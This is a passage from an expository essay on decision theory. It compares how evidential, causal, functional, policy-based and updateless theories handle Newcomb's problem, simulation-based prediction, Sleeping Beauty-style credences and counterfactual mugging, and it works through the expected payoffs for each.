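Spohn compares the two graphs with stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, people should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, as in the smoking lesion problem, Spohn agrees with CDT that someone who wants to smoke should do so. This second story matches Eells's graph. Spohn matches his own graph with a story in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that bypasses smoking. He thinks that a rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke. But this advice helps only people who can still avoid the desire. Those who already have it gain nothing by not smoking,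 because the desire causes cancer whether or not they smoke.

### Had the agent already decided?

Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty about timing. In the toxin puzzle, the agent hears about the offer before the machine examines it, but in Newcomb's problem it may first hear about the boxes when it is standing in front of them. A decision it makes then cannot have caused the forecast. Spohn's graph is correct only if the agent was committed to taking one box before it considered the question.

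Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the one weak part of his account. He replies that people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and that people who reflect on what to do often find they had already decided. A rational agent could have been committed to one-boxing all along simply by being rational, and the predictor could have noticed how consistently rational it was.

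Neal objects that this contradicts the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. He counts a Newcomb problem as genuine only if participants are free to reconsider, and have ample time to do so, after the predictor has filled the boxes. Any deliberation before then might influence the prediction, in which case EDT and CDT would no longer clearly disagree.

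Spohn's account of deciding suggests the reply that someone who changes her mind in front of the boxes was never really committed, and Spohn thinks a good predictor could tell real from apparent commitment. But this reply makes his graph apply to fewer people, and an agent that was uncommitted yesterday can't change that by reasoning well today. The comparison with polar bears is also weak, because almost everyone immediately gives the same answer about the bears, while careful people disagree about Newcomb's problem and sometimes switch sides. Spohn himself was, in his own words, an "ardent two-boxer" for many years after 1976, so a predictor that examined him then would have had good reason to leave the box empty.

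The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, interprets Spohn as recommending that people bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, even if they never expect to face the problem. Schwarz agrees that binding would benefit someone who knew a forecast was coming. But an agent that has bound itself is carrying out a plan when it reaches the boxes, not making a decision, so its behaviour does not show that one-boxing can be a rational decision.

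He also doubts that an agent with no warning has reason to bind itself. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon fills the opaque box only if it has found that the agent would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, which gives $1,000 to those who would one-box in the original and $1,001,000 to those who would two-box. If the two problems are equally likely and the demon is never wrong, two-boxers average $500 more overall. One-boxing is the better disposition only if the original problem is slightly more likely. A commenter on the post argued that the original is more likely, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. That is plausible, but it makes the value of the commitment depend on what the world is like, whereas Spohn needs the agent to be committed just by being rational.

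### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) replaces the agent's decision with the output of a mathematical function. That output has no date, so FDT does not need a decision that comes before the forecast. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent's way of deciding as a fixed function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent should ask which output of this function would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything else that depends on that output.

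Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with calculators. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both work out 6288 + 1048, and one shows 7336, the other will too unless something goes wrong. Neither affects the other, but both displays depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence". It includes ordinary causal dependence as a special case, but not mere correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are correlated, but buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

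A predictor that accurately models the agent computes the same decision the agent does, while a lesion that causes cancer computes nothing. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends in its standard form. An FDT agent that imagines taking both boxes also imagines that the predictor foresaw this, but when it imagines smoking, it leaves its chance of cancer unchanged.

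Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even CDT treats the two problems differently if the agent can commit itself in advance. Before the forecast, an agent that follows CDT would commit to taking only one box, because this would make the predictor more likely to fill that box. It would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this would not improve its chance of survival.

In FDT's graph, arrows run from the function's output to both the act and the forecast, and the agent intervenes on the output. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected winnings again match those under EDT. Even an agent that is almost certain it will one-box has no reason under FDT to take the extra $1,000 as well. To consider taking both boxes, it has to suppose that its function gives a different output, and on that supposition the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty.

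FDT and EDT can also disagree when a predictor is involved. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine a homeowner who hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or has termites and will not pay. If she gets the letter and the predictor is never wrong, paying means losing $1,000 and refusing means losing $1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying.

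FDT and CDT both recommend refusing. Her disposition to pay or refuse affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. If 10% of houses have termites, owners who would refuse lose $100,000 on average. Owners who would pay lose $100,900, because they have termites just as often and also pay $1,000 whenever they have none.

The hard part is working out what depends on the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is given a graph of these dependencies, and call discovering them "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. A predictor that uses only the agent's church membership does not model the agent's reasoning. If nothing else connects the forecast with the agent's function, FDT should recommend taking both boxes. But if the forecast is based on how other members of the church chose, and many of them decide by the same function as the agent, then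 the forecast does depend on that function's output.

### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

If a function outputs "one box" for a given input, it could not have output anything else, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7000. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent must therefore suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be true.

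Schwarz is less optimistic in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept everything that follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On this approach, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities could also become incoherent, because it would be certain that the function gives the supposed output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that it does not.

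Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer in one problem must suppose that FDT's answers to other problems change too. If they do, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of doing something else on another occasion.

He suggests the more modest supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem." This could be true, because for each act there is a possible agent who chooses it. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "The tallest building in town" would refer to a different building if someone built a taller one. Likewise, "my decision algorithm" can refer to whatever algorithm the agent would have had, which could have recommended something else. Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that FDT can use this reading and still recommend one-boxing, smoking and staying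 in Damascus.

According to Kocurek, the impossible supposition is unavoidable only for an agent that knows exactly which function it runs and holds this fixed when it supposes different outputs. Few people know this about themselves, though an artificial agent with access to its own source code might. For such agents, he proposes treating the supposition as a change in how they interpret their words, so that a theorist can still describe their credences with ordinary probabilities. He considers the theory incomplete because the agent still needs a way to pick out the reasonable interpretations.

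Another of Schwarz's objections does not depend on whether the supposition is impossible. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them.

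Suppose that his life is worth 100 without children and 40 with them, that not existing is worth 0, and that he is 80% sure his father used the same function. If his father used a different one, he would have been born anyway. The output "have children" is worth 40, and the output "don't" is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20. Under CDT, he compares 40 with 100 and does not have children, because he already exists and nothing he does now can change that.

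The more modest supposition avoids this result, because the son could have had a different algorithm without his father having had a different one. But it may also weaken FDT's case for cooperating with a twin, because the twin's algorithm might likewise have stayed the same if the agent's had been different.

### Acts, rules and twins

MacDermott and colleagues separate these questions with "mechanised" causal graphs. These graphs give every ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the prediction's mechanism and replaces the vaguer "disposition" node in the usual graph.

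Let D be the decision, Π the decision rule and O what the agent has observed. The three theories maximise different quantities:

- EDT: E(U | D = d, O = o)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), O = o)
- FDT: E(U | do(Π = π))

The first two formulas are the ones given earlier, with the agent's observations, O, added. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the forecast. Its formula also leaves out O, so the agent ignores its observations. The omission makes no difference in the standard Newcomb problem, where the agent does not see the forecast.

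MacDermott and colleagues point out that a version of CDT would also take one box if it intervened on the agent's rule instead of its act and ignored observations. The predictor examined the agent, so the agent's rule is an ordinary physical cause of the prediction. Newcomb's problem therefore does not show that an agent's model needs to include logical dependence as well as physical causation.

The twin prisoner's dilemma does separate them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If the twins run identical source code, intervening on the agent's rule could mean two things.

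Choosing a rule could mean changing what the code physically produces on the agent's own machine. The shared source code is a common cause of both twins' rules, but changing one rule this way does not affect the other. If the agent thinks its twin will cooperate with probability c, a rule of cooperating is worth 1,000,000c and a rule of defecting is worth 1,000,000c + 1,000. Under this interpretation, the agent should defect even though it is choosing a rule.

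Alternatively, it could mean changing what the code does wherever it runs. The twin's rule then changes too, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000. FDT uses this logical notion of dependence and recommends cooperating. EDT also recommends cooperating, whichever notion is used, because the agent's act is evidence about its twin's act.

| Theory | What the agent varies | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
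|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Its act, by conditioning | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Its act, by intervening | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| CDT applied to rules | The rule on its own machine | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | The rule wherever it runs | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent could also reach cooperation by ordinary causal reasoning if it saw itself as setting the source code before anyone copied it. That would not work for agents that think alike without a common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that develop the same decision theory independently, just as humans and aliens might both discover arithmetic. Apart from mere correlation, only logical dependence could then give one species a reason to cooperate with the other.

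The drawback is that nobody knows how to find logical dependencies by observation or experiment. An agent can apply EDT by watching what similar agents choose and what they receive. For CDT, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a randomised trial that assigns acts to such agents in a way the predictor could not foresee. A trial could also randomise decision rules, but changing the code on one machine shows what physically follows from the change, not what would follow if the same code had a different output everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and suggest that a version of EDT that conditions on the rule would probably be an adequate substitute. This version needs only correlations, and they think it would differ from FDT only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion.

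The problem is more pressing when the players are similar but not identical, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT also needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are. Suppose the other prisoner has probability s of deciding by the same function as the agent, and is otherwise equally likely to confess or stay silent. With the earlier prison sentences (one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and if only one confesses, none for the confessor and eight for the other), the agent's expected sentence is s + 4.5(1 − s) years for silence and 5s + 2.5(1 − s) for confession. Silence is better only if s is above one-third.

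We cannot infer s from how often two players choose alike, since they may agree because they reason alike or because they both follow a local custom. Neal compares the ordinary prisoner's dilemma to his impersonal Newcomb problem and concludes that the players should not cooperate.

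## Should the agent believe that it may be inside the predictor's simulation?

Spohn and the defenders of FDT have the agent intervene on something other than its act. Another causal argument for one-boxing keeps the intervention on the act but changes the agent's beliefs about where it is. Suppose the predictor forecasts choices by simulating people in detail, and the simulated people are conscious. An agent thinking about the boxes could then be one of the simulated people. If so, it is choosing before the predictor fills the real boxes, and its choice determines what goes into them.

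In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He points out that people can base their choice on anything they like. For example, someone could think of Camp Kirkville, a counsellor called Andrew and a candy bar, count 27 letters, and take one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson therefore calls the prediction "you-complete", meaning that whoever can make it reliably can predict everything else about you. He concludes that such a predictor must be running a copy of you. Pinching yourself won't show that you are the original, because the copy does the same. Neal (2006) gave much the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

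Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to what the real participant receives. If it isn't, taking one box loses $1,000. Under CDT,

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × s − 1,000 × (1 − s).

With s = ½, one-boxing is better by $499,500. The two acts tie when s is 1/1,001, so a very small suspicion is enough.

This reasoning doesn't require backward causation. In the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the predictor scans the participant, runs the simulation, fills the boxes according to the result, and then presents them to the real participant. One reply compares the agent to someone who descends from a famous person but doesn't know whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Not knowing whether one is the simulated or the real participant is ordinary ignorance of the same kind, which CDT can handle.

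*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) contrasts this argument with Spohn's and with FDT. In those theories, one decision affects both the forecast and the act, whereas in this argument the agent affects only one of them and doesn't know which.

### What a simulated agent wants

A simulated agent never receives any money, and the predictor will presumably end the simulation once it has its answer. The argument therefore assumes that a simulated agent cares about what the real one gets. Aaronson makes this part of the agent's goal, while *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here. An agent that would care only about itself if it were simulated should decide as if it were real, because its choice would make no difference to it in a simulation, and CDT then recommends taking both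 boxes again.

Neal considers such indifference bizarre, because the two people have nearly identical thoughts and neither can rule out being the real one. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so somebody who cared only about their present self would have no reason to care about their own future. The comparison isn't perfect, because your future self will remember your present thoughts, while the real participant won't remember the simulation's. But the simulated agent needs only a little concern for the real participant. At s = ½, one-boxing is better if the simulated agent values a dollar for the real participant at more than a tenth of a cent of its own money.

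Neal sets out the real participant's winnings in a table like this one, where "you" may be either person:

| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are simulated; the real one will take one box | You are simulated; the real one will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

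Two-boxing is better in the first two columns and one-boxing in the last two, so neither act dominates. Under CDT, one-boxing is better by $499,500, however accurate the predictor is. Under EDT, it is better by $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. For a nearly perfect predictor this is about twice the CDT figure, because EDT also treats one-boxing as evidence that the other person probably one-boxes.

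Neal concludes that nearly perfect predictors give no reason to prefer EDT to CDT. One-boxing seems most compelling when the predictor is almost never wrong. If a predictor can be that accurate only by simulating the agent, CDT also recommends one-boxing in those cases.

### Halving and thirding

If the predictor always runs one simulation, a credence of one half in being simulated seems natural. The right credence is less clear if there may have been no simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it runs no simulation and fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. One-boxers find the box full with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and two-boxers with probability 0.25, so the predictor is 75% accurate.

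This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer ½, because she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" answer ⅓, because in a long series of such experiments only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

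The agent facing the boxes could be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. If the agent is a halver, it assigns tails a probability of ½ and splits that equally between the last two possibilities, so its credence that it is simulated is ¼. If it is a thirder, it assigns ⅓ to each of the three possibilities, including being simulated.

Both credences are high enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing with the usual prizes. But suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. The advantage of one-boxing is then

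- with thirding, ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 400,000 = $66,667
- with halving, ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 400,000 = −$50,000.

Before the problem begins, an agent would expect $750,000 from one-boxing and $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000 from two-boxing. Thirding therefore leads CDT to the policy with the higher expected payoff, while halving leads it to the other.

The policy of one-boxing gains $1,000,000 in the half of cases with a simulation and gives up $400,000 in every case, for an average gain of $100,000. Thirding weights each position by how often it occurs, so it gives this average gain divided by 1.5, the average number of positions per case. Halving treats being simulated after tails as half as likely as being real after heads, although the two occur equally often.

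The opposite is true for EDT. An EDT agent that thinks its counterpart will choose as it does already takes both choices into account. If it also gives tails extra weight because tails produces two agents, it counts the second agent twice. The table shows how large the visible prize must be for each combination to favour taking both boxes. The correct figure, judged in advance, is $500,000.

| | Halving | Thirding |
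|---|---|---|
| CDT | $333,333 | $500,000 |
| EDT | $500,000 | $666,667 |

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, had also argued that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halvers. Briggs uses two methods, one based on Dutch books (sets of bets that an agent's credences lead it to accept although it is bound to lose overall) and the other on rules that score how accurate credences are. Briggs concludes that the right approach to Sleeping Beauty depends on the right approach to decision theory. This is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that credences should depend only on evidence, because someone undecided between EDT and CDT could not say how likely it was that the coin had landed heads.

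Neal supports thirding without appealing to a decision theory. His principle is that people should condition on the fact that somebody exists with exactly their memories. Two wakings instead of one make it roughly twice as likely that somebody has any particular set of detailed memories. This argument needs the two experiences to differ slightly. A simulation identical to the real participant's experience would not make those memories any more likely to exist, so the principle would leave the probability of tails at ½.

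Another drawback of halving is that it makes a CDT follower's choice depend on where the predictor's errors come from. Suppose the predictor always runs one accurate simulation, but an assistant fills the box wrongly a quarter of the time. Halfers and thirders now agree that the agent has a 50% chance of being simulated. A simulated agent's choice changes the probability of a full box by 50 percentage points, so with $400,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing is better by ½ × $500,000 − ½ × $400,000 = $50,000. A halfer would take one box here and two boxes when the predictor tossed a coin, although each policy has the same expected payoff in both cases.

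### Several unreliable simulations

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person perfectly, because quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a physical state and a person's choice might depend on whether a particular memory happened to surface. A predictor might therefore run several simulations and predict the most common choice. Neal analyses a case with three simulations, in which choices vary only because the real and simulated participants each deliberately randomise, taking one box with probability p.

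The majority takes one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, the same formula as for the agent with three friends. The real participant's expected winnings are

1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p).

The agent's expected winnings are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, or p ≈ 0.99983. Two-boxing very occasionally gains an expected eight cents over always taking one box, because it brings in $1,000 if the agent is real and seldom changes the majority if the agent is simulated.

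An agent using CDT can reach the same figure from its own point of view. It has a ¼ chance of being real and a ¾ chance of being simulated, and a simulated agent's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000,

which is zero at the same p. Neal also notes that this value is stable: if p rises above it, two-boxing looks better and the agent lowers p again. He takes the case to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make a single choice.

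The formula also has a solution that is worse for the agent. If the agent is certain that its counterparts will take both boxes, its own choice can't change the majority, so one-boxing costs an expected $250 and gains nothing. CDT then recommends two-boxing, and the real participant leaves with $1,000. With three simulations, an agent reaches this outcome only if p starts below about 0.00017. With 101 simulations, that threshold rises to about 0.3, because a single simulation is much less likely to decide the majority.

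### When others respond in more complicated ways

Cooper and colleagues ask whether every problem with a predictor or a twin can be treated as if it contained simulations. They use "dependant" for anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. If the agent performs an act with probability p, the dependant performs it with probability F(p), where F is the "dependence function". An exact copy has F(p) = p. The 75% accurate predictor has F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

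They look for self-locating beliefs that would let CDT recommend the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility as judged before the problem begins. They calculate this expected utility as EDT would, by conditioning on the policy. Whether an agent should care about ex ante expected utility once the problem has begun is a separate question.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already solved the case in which every dependant is an exact copy. They used "generalised thirding", in which the agent's credence that it is in a given position is proportional to the number of times it expects to be there. In such cases, the ex ante optimal policy is always compatible with CDT, meaning that an agent that expects to follow the policy finds no other act better than the ones it prescribes. This condition is close to what Skyrms and Jeffrey called ratifiability.

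The main example of Cooper and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma in which Dorothea plays against her twin, Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

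F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly like this if each time she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were seven positions, six of them simulations, and give each a credence of 1/7. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations disagree and Theodora cooperates on the other occasion. Overall, cooperating is better than defecting by

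(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

This formula is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. It is negative at p = 0, so always defecting is also compatible.

| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility judged in advance | Compatible with CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

CDT is compatible with both the best policy and the worst. Dorothea would not stay at 0.36 for long, since any small change in p would make her want to move further away. Always defecting is stable, and CDT gives her no reason to prefer 0.88 to it.

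Cooper and colleagues give three ways of putting simulations into a problem. The first reproduces the dependence exactly, as in Dorothea's case, but it works only if F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. It fails, for example, for F(p) = 4p(1 − p), where the dependant is certain to act if p is ½ and certain not to if p is 0. At p = ½, the simulations might all make the choice they would make at p = 0. The dependant could not tell the two cases apart, so it could not be certain to act in one and certain not to in the other.

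Their second method uses approximations. In another version of the example, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both occasions with that same probability, so her probability of cooperating on each occasion is its square root. No finite number of simulations gives a square root exactly, but Theodora could run many simulations, treat the fraction that cooperate as Dorothea's policy, and respond to that. With enough simulations, always cooperating is the only policy compatible with CDT, and it is also the best policy to choose in advance. For any continuous F, some sequence of compatible policies approaches the best policy as the approximation improves. Cooper and colleagues admit that odd enough approximations can also lead to many other policies.

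The third method reproduces only how F responds to small changes around the policy the agent expects to follow. This is enough for CDT, because CDT compares acts while holding the expected policy fixed. The method requires F to be differentiable, roughly meaning that its graph has no jumps or corners.

### Thirding without simulations

"Generalised generalised thirding" (GGT) also requires a differentiable F but does not use the simulations. It gives each dependant a weight, ρ, and the agent's credence that it is in a dependant's position is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times that position occurs. Another function specifies what the dependant would do if the agent were in the dependant's position and chose a given act. The weight and this function must fit F, meaning that as the agent's policy moves towards an act, the dependant's behaviour moves towards the corresponding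 response at ρ times the speed.

In the central theorem, the slope for an act is the initial rate at which ex ante expected utility changes as the policy moves towards that act. A policy is compatible with CDT and GGT exactly when this slope is zero or negative for every act. The best policy always meets this condition, but a policy that is only better than its near neighbours can meet it too. So can a policy at a minimum, such as Dorothea's at 0.36, because the slope there is zero. The theorem assumes that choices at different times are independent once everyone's policies are fixed.

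The weights are not unique. In the version with medication, if Dorothea expects to cooperate, she can give Theodora a weight of 1 and be two-thirds confident that she is in Theodora's position. She can also double the weight, which raises this credence to four-fifths and halves the effect she attributes to her act there. Cooperating is better in both cases, which is reassuring about the recommendation. But the credences look less like beliefs about where Dorothea is, because evidence about her location should favour one figure over the other, and nothing in the case favours either.

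No such approach works for every discontinuous F. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a problem whose best policy is incompatible with CDT under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, expects its act to make that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to positions that cannot occur.

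A case with two predictors shows how this can happen. Each predictor votes to fill the opaque box only if the agent is certain to take that box alone, and the box stays empty only if both vote against filling it. The best policy is to be certain to take only the opaque box, since any chance of taking both boxes makes both predictors vote against. Yet an agent that expects to follow this policy does better by deviating. If it is the real participant, it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If it is one of the predictors, changing its vote makes no difference, because the other predictor still votes to fill the box.

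### Prediction without simulation

Aaronson's commenters objected that the predictor needs to predict only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. He replied that people could base the choice on any memory they liked. But most people don't decide by counting letters, and a predictor could do well without simulating the few who do. One commenter added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

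Neal recommends taking two boxes when the predictor relies on statistics. He argues that near-perfect accuracy is different, because a choice might depend on something as small as a pencil breaking during a calculation. He also assumes functionalism, the view that anything that functions like a mind is conscious. If a detailed simulation had no experiences, a conscious agent would know that it was not a simulation, and Neal would treat the simulation like any other statistical method.

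Neal does not analyse what an agent should do if it merely suspects that the predictor uses simulation. This case is important because, with the usual prizes and thirding, CDT favours taking one box whenever the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor ran a conscious simulation of it. The chance is surely lower than that if the predictor is an interviewer who chatted with the agent yesterday, but it might not be if the predictor is a machine that scanned the agent's brain. Neal does mention that an agent in this position might worry that there is no real participant and no money. That worry should not change its choice, since the choice makes no difference if there is nothing to win.

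### An agent that knows it is real

Suppose the predictor tells the agent, "You are the real participant." If the predictor would also tell a simulated agent this, the message is no evidence. If the predictor never lies, even to simulated people, the message settles the question and CDT recommends taking both boxes. This predictor can't give a simulated agent the same message without lying, but it might predict the agent's response another way. For instance, it could know that followers of CDT who trust the message will take both boxes, and so leave the opaque box empty.

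The same difficulty arises with twins who can tell themselves apart, such as the pair with differently coloured shoes that Cooper and colleagues mention. On the usual view of self-locating belief, a twin who sees blue shoes gives no credence to being the one in red, so CDT recommends defecting. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues allow the agent to give credence to positions that don't match what it observes. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything certain to act as it does, even a prediction. This preserves the mathematics, but an agent that can see its own shoes has no ordinary uncertainty about which twin it is.

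Such an agent can still find a causal reason to one-box if it intervenes on its policy. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops this idea as policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT). The agent chooses the act a that maximises

Σ P(o | do(policy = π_a)) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and π_a means "be the kind of agent that takes act a in this problem". Barnett uses the same causal graph as CDT and changes only where the agent intervenes. Barnett thinks the theory is probably equivalent to Spohn's, but finds Spohn's decision node obscure because its possible values are whole decision situations.

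The policy node needs a physical location. Barnett places it at the earliest physical thing that represents and faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as a program's original source code or some of a person's neurons. If the node stood for whatever first determined the agent's choice, then in a deterministic universe it would be the universe's initial state.

In one of Barnett's examples, a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a system that runs it. The policy node is the writing on the whiteboard. Because that writing causes both systems' behaviour, PCDT recommends that they cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the professor writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory" and the students happen to produce identical algorithms, each system's policy originates with its own designer. Changing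 one system's policy would not change the other's, so PCDT recommends that each defect. FDT recommends cooperating in both cases.

Barnett's theory therefore avoids FDT's impossible suppositions, but its advice depends on where the node is placed. Barnett worries that the lesion in the smoking problem might count as part of the agent's policy, in which case the agent would pretend to control it and refuse to smoke. Barnett finds it natural to leave the lesion out but concedes that the general boundary of the policy looks arbitrary. Applying the theory to people is a further problem, because their way of deciding can change between the forecast and the choice.

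In PCDT, the agent also does not condition on anything it has observed since the time of the policy node. It takes one box even when both boxes are transparent and it can see the million dollars.

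## Should the agent choose as if it had not yet learned where it stands?

Unlike Barnett's theory, EDT and CDT both recommend taking everything when the boxes are transparent. Gibbard and Harper used this version of Newcomb's problem to answer the one-boxers' taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) explains their reply. A reliable predictor foresees that followers of EDT will take both boxes once they can see inside, so it leaves them only the $1,000. People who would take only the predictor's box, whatever they saw in it, get rich. So if wealth were the test of a theory, one that looks crazy would do better than EDT.

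The predictor now has to forecast how the agent will respond to what it sees, and there are four possible policies:

| If the predictor's box is full | If it is empty | Accurate forecasts | The agent leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take it alone | "One box" | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | "Both boxes" | $1,000 |
| Take it alone | Take both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
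| Take both | Take it alone | Neither | – |

Meacham excludes agents that would make every forecast wrong, and assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty when it could accurately make either forecast. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do if it saw the million. An agent can then get the million without being willing to leave with nothing.

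Schwarz defends two-boxing here because it guarantees an extra $1,000, and accepts that people who choose this way nearly always end up poorer.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that leaves the $1,000 behind at least receives a million dollars because of its policy. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the agent gives up money and receives nothing in return. A completely honest predictor tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

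With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor is right with probability R, paying is worth 5,000R − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − R), so paying is better whenever R is above 50.5%.

But you hear about the offer only after the coin has landed, when paying costs $100 and brings you nothing. The wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both EDT and CDT recommend refusing at this point, although both would have favoured agreeing to the deal beforehand.

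Nesov stipulates that you will never meet the predictor again, and that the coin landed heads in hardly any other quantum branches. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the predictor has not yet looked up. If the digit turns out to be odd, it is odd in every possible world, so nobody anywhere receives the reward.

### Updateless choice

An updateless agent pays in Nesov's problem. Wei Dai (2009) proposed this way of choosing in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the agent is a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an act. The agent has fixed probabilities for the ways the world might be. Given its input, it chooses the output with the highest expected utility across all of those worlds, including any in which a predictor works out what it would do with that input. In Nesov's problem, heads and tails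 therefore keep a weight of one half each, and learning that the coin landed tails "doesn't affect anything", as a later post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, puts it.

In a later version, which McAllister (2011) sets out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses all its outputs together. Let f be a policy that assigns an act to every possible input. Its value is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

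where the sum runs over the possible histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best policy before it receives any input, and afterwards only looks up what the policy prescribes. The change matters if, for example, two copies of the agent wake in rooms marked 1 and 2 and receive a reward only for pressing different buttons. Looking for the best output one room at a time would not tell either copy which button to press, but a policy can assign a different button to each room.

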